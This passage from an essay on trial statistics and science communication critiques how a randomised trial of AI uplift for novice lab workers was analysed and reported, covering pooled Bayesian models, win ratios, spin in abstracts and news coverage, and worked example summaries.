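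Before the trial, the team should simulate thousands of datasets in which AI makes no difference and count how often the rule claims a benefit. It should then simulate datasets in which AI doubles the success rate and count how often the rule wrongly rules out a doubling. These simulations estimate the rule's error rates, which the 95% and 5% thresholds alone do not guarantee.

The main weakness is that the assumption about how similar AI's effects are across tasks may be false, even if it was registered. Readers therefore need to know exactly what the model estimates, the full prior distributions, how the results change under other priors, and whether the software converged on a stable answer. Hong and colleagues report convergence well. They ran four chains of 2,000 iterations, discarded the first half of each as warm-up, and checked convergence numerically and visually. They also published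 their code, but the paper leaves out the priors, and readers should not have to search the code for them.

Independent reanalysis would also help. The 2026 guidelines cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. Other analysts could easily get a pooled ratio different from 1.32, even if they found an effect in the same direction.

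### Describing what people did

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also think that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, and that learning how AI changes what people do is more useful. They would record the number and type of mistakes in each segment of the work, and give observers' notes the same standing as the success counts when reporting results. Observers should write down what participants do without guessing what they think or feel, and ideally several should work independently.

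Such detail can lead to practical measures. The Los Alamos team saw that an AI system's wrong instructions about equipment confused participants, and suggested that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. The team could not have got this idea from success rates alone. The reanalysis of notebooks from the Active Site cloning task was similarly useful.

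But differences between people are a reason to randomise and calculate the uncertainty. We cannot tell from observation alone which mistakes AI caused. Decisions about AI models are also closer to yes-or-no than Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, since developers already use uplift trials when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

Their rule of thumb for sample size shows the problem. They suggest that the AI group should have about 1/p people, where p is the probability that a would-be attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If p is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. Even then, one success would not show that the person needed AI.

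Their advice on choosing tasks is stronger. They want tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. A floor effect in the control arm is a problem only if the AI arm is at the floor too. If nobody in Active Site's control arm had finished the core tasks, five finishers in the AI arm would have been enough for a significant result (one-sided P = 0.03), instead of the 13 the trial needed.

### One table for all the results

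When few participants finish a trial, the report should base its claims about finishing on the primary endpoint. A model can add a range of plausible effects, provided the report states how much that range depends on the model. Step counts and observations can help explain where people stopped and what to test next. If one of these analyses gives a favourable result, the team should report it clearly but not substitute it for an inconclusive primary result.

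The table below shows how a report could set this out, using the Active Site results as an example. Ratios compare the AI arm with the control arm.

| Question | When the team specified it | Estimate | 95% interval | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did more people complete all three core tasks? (primary) | In advance; one success threshold lowered before unblinding | Difference −1.4 points; risk ratio 0.79 | −9.9 to +6.9 points; 0.24 to 2.62 | People who left early count as not finishing |
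| Did more people succeed at cell culture? (secondary) | In advance | Risk ratio 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | One of four tasks, not adjusted |
| At molecular cloning? (secondary) | In advance | Risk ratio 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | One of four tasks, not adjusted |
| At virus production? (secondary) | In advance; threshold lowered before unblinding | Risk ratio 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | Includes people who never gained access to the task |
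| At RNA quantification? (secondary) | In advance | Risk ratio 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | Nobody had more than 17 sessions for it |
| Did more regular attenders succeed at cell culture? | In advance, as a supporting analysis | Risk ratio 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 | AI did not affect who kept attending |
| Did more people reach the milestones? | In advance | Risk ratios from 0.99 to 1.97 | All four include 1 | The milestones measure useful progress |
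| Did people complete the core tasks sooner? | In advance, as exploratory | 0.1 days later | 1.3 days sooner to 1.5 days later | People who left would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stayed |
| Did people succeed at cell culture sooner? | In advance, as exploratory | 6.0 days sooner | 1.0 to 11.1 days sooner | Same as above |
| Did people get further through the steps? | Exploratory; no date given for the ladders | Probability of benefit from 80.9% to 96.4% | Odds ratios include 1 on all four tasks | One odds ratio holds at every step of a task |
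| What is the pooled effect on the core tasks? | Post hoc | Risk ratio 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | AI's effects on the five tasks are related |
| What is the effect on a "typical" task? | Post hoc | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | The five tasks represent others like them |

A full report would list the milestone, time and step results for every task, so that readers don't have to wonder why the team chose cell culture. The last column matters most when results seem to conflict, because it shows, for example, that the pooled ratio of 1.32 depends on an assumption and the primary result does not.

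### An ordinal outcome, a ranked composite or a joint model?

The next trial could make partial progress part of its primary endpoint, and there are several ways to do this. The Active Site counts can illustrate them. Nobody could finish the core tasks without succeeding at cell culture, so everyone falls into one of three levels:

| Best result | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 | 5 |
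| Succeeded at cell culture but did not complete all three | 49 | 37 |
| Did not succeed at cell culture | 24 | 34 |

An ordinal model gives an odds ratio of about 1.6 for reaching a higher level with AI (approximate 95% interval 0.85 to 3.0).

A ranked composite, such as the win ratio in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, would compare 77 × 76 = 5,852 pairs of people here. The AI arm wins 1,950 pairs, loses 1,253 and ties the rest. The win ratio is 1,950 ÷ 1,253, or about 1.56, with an approximate interval from 0.86 to 2.8.

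The researchers compare completion first, but it decides only 649 pairs, of which the AI arm wins 284 and loses 365. Cell culture decides the other 2,554, about 80% of the decided pairs, and the AI arm wins 1,666 of those. The win ratio therefore favours AI even though fewer people finished with it. Because a rare outcome carries little weight even when it is ranked first, a team that uses a win ratio should publish the wins and losses at each level.

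A joint model keeps the effects on cell culture and on completion separate, but lets the first inform the second. How much it does so depends on how similar the model assumes the two effects to be. This simplified calculation combines the two observed odds ratios, ignoring the fact that they come from the same people:

| Assumed relationship between the two true odds ratios | Estimated odds ratio for completion | Approximate 95% interval |
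|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.52 | 0.84 to 2.76 |
| Usually within a factor of 2.7 of each other | 1.25 | 0.51 to 3.04 |
| Usually within a factor of 7 | 1.00 | 0.32 to 3.10 |
| Unrelated | 0.78 | 0.20 to 3.02 |

The same data can therefore suggest that AI helps people finish, hinders them or makes no difference, depending on an assumed relationship that one trial can hardly estimate. This assumption is easier to see in a joint model than in an ordinal outcome or a win ratio, because it appears as a number that readers can change. But a joint model is a poor primary analysis until several trials have measured both effects, because its result depends on that number.

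The choice between the other options depends on the purpose of the trial. If researchers want to know whether AI helps people make progress, an ordinal outcome is a sensible primary endpoint, and it is easier to explain than a win ratio. If they are worried that novices could complete dangerous work, completion should remain the primary endpoint. They could then test the ordinal outcome after completion, or split the 5% significance level between the two.

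### What the next trial should fix in advance

Researchers should plan for several possible success rates. The Active Site team based its sample size on one set of assumed rates, and errors in those assumptions compound across a sequence of tasks. If the tasks were independent and each success rate turned out to be half what the team expected, the completion rate would fall to an eighth, from 18.8% to about 2.4%. Simulating such cases would show whether the team could still learn anything from the primary endpoint.

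The team should also decide what to do if success is rare. It could register a rule that the trial will run for another four weeks if fewer than 10% of all participants have completed the core tasks by the planned end. Whoever applies the rule would see only the combined total for both arms, so they could not use it to favour either. The 2026 guidelines similarly recommend monitoring a trial against thresholds that the team sets beforehand.

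The team should file a dated registration that defines each step in the ladder and states who will judge it. A pilot should check that people cannot pass a step just by trying many options, and that those who pass it are more likely to finish. If human graders judge a step, the pilot should also measure how often they agree. If the team also lets everyone attempt every segment, as the Los Alamos researchers proposed, it should register those results separately from the ladder.

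For a Bayesian analysis, the registration should include the priors for the effect of AI and for how much that effect differs between tasks, along with at least one sceptical alternative. It should also state the rule-out margin and the scale on which it applies.

Finally, the team should write down what it will conclude if the results disagree. For example:

| Interval for completion | Interval for progress | Conclusion |
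|---|---|---|
| Entirely above no effect | Any | AI helped people finish; the margin helps show whether the gain matters |
| Includes no effect and extends past the margin | Entirely above no effect | AI helped people progress; its effect on finishing is unresolved, so a longer trial is worthwhile |
| Includes no effect and extends past the margin | Includes no effect | Both effects are unresolved |
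| Includes no effect but ends below the margin | Entirely above no effect | AI helped people progress, but the trial excludes a gain in finishing as large as the margin |
| Entirely below no effect | Entirely above no effect | AI helped people progress but made them less likely to finish; the team should look for the cause |

With a margin of five percentage points, the Active Site trial would leave both effects unresolved. If a trial is about a hazard, its plan should also state which of these conclusions would lead to stricter safeguards, and whether an unresolved result would.

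## How should a result compatible with benefit be put into words?

With a margin of five percentage points, the Active Site trial leaves open whether AI access helped novices finish the core tasks. Writers have short, familiar phrases for "it worked" and "it didn't work", but none for a result compatible with both. People describing the trial, including the team that ran it, have often used one or the other.

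### What the team wrote

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that access to mid-2025 models did not "substantially increase" how many novices finished complex laboratory work, but that the models were "associated" with "a modest performance benefit". Both claims go beyond the data, the first by ruling out a substantial increase and the second by asserting a benefit.

The first half depends on what "substantially" means. The trial excludes a gain of 15 percentage points on the primary endpoint, but the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, and most people would call a doubling substantial.

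In the second half, "modest" fits the estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task but not the credible interval, which runs from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling. "Associated with" expresses caution about a different problem. Researchers use it in observational studies because the groups may differ in other ways, which randomisation largely prevents. In this trial, it is uncertain whether there was any benefit beyond chance, yet the sentence presents the benefit as established.

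The abstract also gives the two completion rates and the P value of 0.759, but no counts and no interval for the primary endpoint. Its only interval comes from the supporting post-hoc model, so people who read only the abstract aren't told how uncertain the main result is.

In two neighbouring sentences of their discussion, Hong and colleagues present uncertain results as definite ones. They write that AI access "did not improve" completion of the core tasks, adding that the low number of finishers limits what the trial can show. They then write that it "did improve cell culture performance". For each outcome, the interval includes both no effect and a useful gain. The claim about cell culture has some further support, because people with AI also succeeded sooner on average, but that was one of five exploratory comparisons of time to success that the team had planned.

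A more accurate sentence would be "More people succeeded at cell culture with AI (53 of 77) than without it (42 of 76), but chance could plausibly explain the difference." Only the claim that AI caused the difference needs a hedge, because the counts describe what happened.

In its summary for general readers, Active Site writes that "although not statistically significant, the results suggest a positive trend". The trend is in the overlapping procedural steps. One fewer person completed the full set of core tasks with AI than without it. But the sentence directly before the quoted one is about completing the full set, so a reader would naturally assume that more people did so with AI. The summary does say later that the confidence intervals are wide and that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

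### Is a near miss a trend?

Calling a P value of 0.059 a "trend" towards significance suggests that it would have fallen to 0.05 if the trial had continued. Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014) objected in *Trap of trends to statistical significance* that extra data often make a near-significant P value larger.

How often this would happen to the cell culture result is easy to estimate. Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is about 1.56 for a one-sided P of 0.059. Suppose the team now recruits a fraction f more participants. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the P value rises is:

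P(rises) = Φ[ −z × (√(1 + f) − 1) ÷ √f ]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The last column of the table assumes instead that AI has no effect on cell culture and that the first 153 people differed by chance.

| Extra participants | P value rises, flat prior | P value rises, if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (10% more) | 40% | 60% |
| 77 (50% more) | 31% | 69% |
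| 153 (100% more) | 26% | 74% |

Even on the assumption more favourable to AI, doubling the size of the trial would weaken the result about one time in four. It would bring P below 0.05 about 71% of the time, which is encouraging but doesn't justify describing the result as approaching significance. The primary endpoint doesn't show even a nearly significant benefit to extrapolate from, because the observed difference favours the control arm.

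### What everyone else wrote

The headline by Rodriguez and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, presupposes that the models gave no uplift, and they also write that the models "failed to uplift" participants. The trial did not establish this. A sounder headline would have been "Why did so few novices with AI succeed at cloning?", which their analysis does help to answer. Only 12 of 77 succeeded, whatever the models contributed.

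Hindustan Times reported that the models "provided no significant uplift". A statistician will read this as a statement about a test, but almost everyone else will take it to mean that there was no uplift worth mentioning. The next sentence is much better, because it says that four people with AI completed the core tasks, one fewer than in the control group. Later the article says that people who relied more on chatbots performed no better. This repeats the paper's mistake of treating an uncertain estimate as evidence of no relationship, and omits that the paper made the claim only about cell culture.

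Other writers overclaimed in favour of AI. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, correctly gives the success rate with AI but omits the 55% rate without it, so a reader could easily credit the models with the whole 69%.

A single sentence can also overstate both a benefit and the lack of one. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that people with AI "performed better on individual virology tasks" but saw "no meaningful improvement" across the whole workflow. Neither claim is established, though together they read as a balanced summary and are close to what the paper's own abstract implies. The AI arm did worse at cloning, and every task's interval includes no effect. For the whole workflow, the data cannot exclude a doubling of the completion rate, which many people would find meaningful.

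*From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the abstract's "modest", describing the effect of language models in physical laboratories as one that "remains modest and task-dependent". The trial also can't support "task-dependent", because its results fit identical effects on the core tasks at least as well as different ones. The paper could have replaced both words with "uncertain".

Two of the trial's authors drew different lessons in interviews for the Hindustan Times article. Joe Torres said that the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background, while Luca Righetti said that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. Torres was mostly addressing what AI adds, and Righetti what novices can do. The trial is evidence against a very large average gain from AI, but five of the nine novices who finished did so without it. A summary that confuses the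 two questions can present the nine finishers as evidence of uplift, or the lack of a clear difference as evidence that novices can't do the work.

### Research on "spin"

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) defined spin as reporting that presents a treatment as beneficial despite a non-significant primary outcome, or that distracts readers from that outcome. The definition applies to writers "whatever their motive", so it includes wording that was not meant to mislead. They examined 72 reports of trials published in 2006 and found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the abstracts (58%). More than 40% of the reports had spin in at least two sections of the main text, according to Global Family Doctor's summary, *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?*

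Later reviews found similar results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) covered 93 trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form, in 20 trials, was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant finding "encouraging" or noting a "trend toward improvement". By that standard, Active Site's "positive trend" is spin, and the abstract's "modest performance benefit" probably is too. Deciding what counts as spin takes judgment, so these percentages are imprecise and depend on the reviewers' criteria.

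Press releases and news items tend to repeat the spin in a trial's abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) followed 41 trials from the scientific article to the news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 had press releases and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 without it, only three had a press release that added some. The study did not randomise abstracts, so the pattern could partly reflect weaker trials attracting worse coverage at every stage. But journalists often work from the abstract and press release, and the simplest explanation is that they repeat what they find there.

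The wording of a result seems to affect what readers believe, even when they are specialists. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review, describes an experiment in which Boutron and colleagues gave cancer researchers abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the effect may be very small. These readers also rated the trial as less rigorous, yet were more interested in reading the full article. Patients and carers may be more susceptible. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested news stories about drug treatments, and the spun versions raised readers' belief that the treatment would work by roughly two points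 out of ten.

All this research started from the worry that doctors and drug companies want treatments to look good. In a trial of a possible hazard, the convenient result is no effect, so a definition of spin should also cover unsupported claims of no effect. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined trials published after the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on P values and found that abstracts commonly confused a lack of evidence for an effect with evidence that there was none. The myeloma study also counted unsupported claims of equivalence, and found them in five of its 71 trials. The Active Site team's most questionable phrases mostly lean towards overstating uplift, although a reader might suspect the team of playing it down because an industry body of AI companies provided part of its funding.

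### "Compatible with"

*Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019), a comment in *Nature* with more than 800 signatories, proposed no longer dividing results into significant and non-significant. It suggested calling confidence intervals "compatibility intervals" and discussing the practical meaning of the values inside them, especially the estimate and the two limits. In this style, the primary result of the Active Site trial would read: "Completion was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the data are also reasonably compatible with anything from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher."

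This is accurate, and it avoids both "AI helped" and "AI didn't help". However, "compatible with" is easy to abuse. The risk ratio's interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so all of the following are true:

- The result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate.
- The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters.
- The result is compatible with AI making no difference.

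A writer can pick whichever description suits the argument. The phrase "compatible with benefit" also becomes easier to apply as a trial becomes less informative. If three people in each arm attempted the core tasks and nobody finished, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −56 to +56 percentage points. That result would be compatible with an enormous benefit only because the trial had provided almost no information.

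Giving both ends of the interval removes most of the risk of misleading readers, since a reader who sees −56 to +56 will not be impressed by the +56. The estimate should be reported too. "Compatible with benefit" should mean that the interval includes both no effect and a gain large enough to matter, so the writer has to say how large a gain would matter. For the Active Site trial, one could write "compatible with no effect and with a gain of five percentage points". This wording still leaves out the possibility of harm, so it can't replace the interval.

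John Ioannidis, a critic of unreliable medical research, raised a more basic objection to the proposal in 2019. He replied that without rules fixed beforehand, researchers would find it easier to present any result as favourable. The history of spin gives him some support. But researchers did this in 42 of 72 abstracts despite a significance threshold, and a team can drop the word "significant" from its conclusions while still registering a primary endpoint and a margin.

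### Standard phrases for certainty

Writers of medical guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, matched a form of words to each level. Applied to an uplift trial, the statements would be:

| Certainty | Statement |
|---|---|
| High | AI access increases completion |
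| Moderate | AI access probably increases completion |
| Low | AI access may increase completion |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of AI access on completion |

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and loses levels for problems such as imprecision. The Active Site result would probably lose two levels for imprecision because it rests on nine finishers. It could lose another for indirectness if the question is about current models or about people with harmful aims, who were not in the trial.

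The system is valuable because everyone uses the same words for the same level of certainty, but "may" is ambiguous. With low certainty and an estimate close to zero, the standard statement would be that AI access "may result in little to no difference" in completion. For cell culture, where the AI arm was 13.6 points ahead, it would be that AI access "may increase" success. In ordinary English, something that may increase success also may not, so both statements could describe either result. The statement about completion would also sound reassuring to someone worried about misuse, although a doubling remains possible. "Very uncertain", followed by the interval, is safer for the primary endpoint.

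Some organisations assign a probability range to each word they use for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" for roughly 80% to 90%. The pooled model's 85.5% probability of benefit for a typical task would therefore be "likely" on the IPCC scale and "highly likely" on the British one, while the 77.8% for the core tasks falls between two British categories. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people reading IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numerical range beside the phrase helped.

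If a report on the trial used the IPCC's likelihood terms, it would have to apply them to the size of the benefit as well as to whether there was one. It could say, "If the pooled model's assumptions hold, AI access likely raised success on the core tasks (78%). A gain of at least a quarter was about as likely as not (52%), and a doubling was very unlikely (7%)." The first quoted sentence alone would match the model's results, but most readers would imagine a larger benefit.

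Researchers sometimes leave intervals out of public summaries because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, whereas a vague verbal statement that there was some uncertainty reduced it more. A range around an unemployment figure is simpler than an interval that includes both harm and benefit, so the finding may not fully apply to such intervals. It is still a good reason to print "from ten fewer to seven more" in a newspaper instead of "the results were uncertain".

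### Three summaries of the same trial

An abstract has to work for people who will never open the paper, so the primary endpoint comes first, with its interval:

> Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to use the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus frontier language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks, 4 of 77 people with the models and 5 of 76 without them completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production (risk difference −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9; risk ratio 0.79, 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with a reduction, no effect or a doubling of the completion rate. The four secondary endpoints each measured success at a single task, and all four intervals included no effect.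 The interval for cell culture came closest to excluding it (53 of 77 against 42 of 76; risk ratio 1.25, 0.97 to 1.62, unadjusted). In an exploratory analysis, people with the models tended to get further through the steps of each task (probability of benefit 81% to 96%). A post-hoc model that pooled five tasks gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The tasks were simplified and separate, and the trial did not include experienced biologists or later models.

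For a news reader, whole people are easier to follow than ratios. A fair headline would be "Trial leaves open whether AI helps beginners in the lab", and the story could begin:

> In the summer of 2025, researchers in Massachusetts gave 153 beginners eight weeks to work on laboratory tasks that model part of the process of making a virus, using low-risk materials. Four of the 77 people who had AI chatbots as well as the internet finished the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few finishers, nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped, hindered or made no difference. For every 100 beginners given a chatbot, the result is compatible with anything from about ten fewer finishers to about seven more. There were hints that the chatbots helped. With them, 53 people succeeded at growing cells, against 42 without them, though a gap of that size could be luck.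 More people with chatbots also got partway through the tasks, a finding the researchers call exploratory. In a calculation added afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate is also compatible with no benefit. The trial tested only beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025, not trained scientists or newer chatbots.

A policy official mostly needs to know which effects are still possible. The version below therefore starts with what the trial excludes, and it gives the absolute success rate, which matters for judging a hazard whether or not AI raised it:

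> This trial makes a large average benefit from mid-2025 AI models unlikely for novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one that could matter. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on simplified tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of 77 people with AI and the internet completed the three core tasks (5%, interval 2% to 13%), as did five of 76 with the internet alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points fewer finishers with AI to 6.9 points more, which excludes a gain of 15 points but not one of five. Most of the supporting results favour AI, but none is conclusive. The intervals for the planned comparisons of individual tasks all include no effect, the finding that people with AI got further through the steps is exploratory, and the pooled estimate (1.42 times the success rate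 on a typical task, interval 0.74 to 2.62) is post hoc. These are averages, so a few people could have benefited much more. The trial did not cover trained biologists, teams, a complete project from start to finish, or models released after August 2025. A later analysis found that 2026 models gave better advice on one of the tasks, but it did not test whether novices succeeded with that advice.
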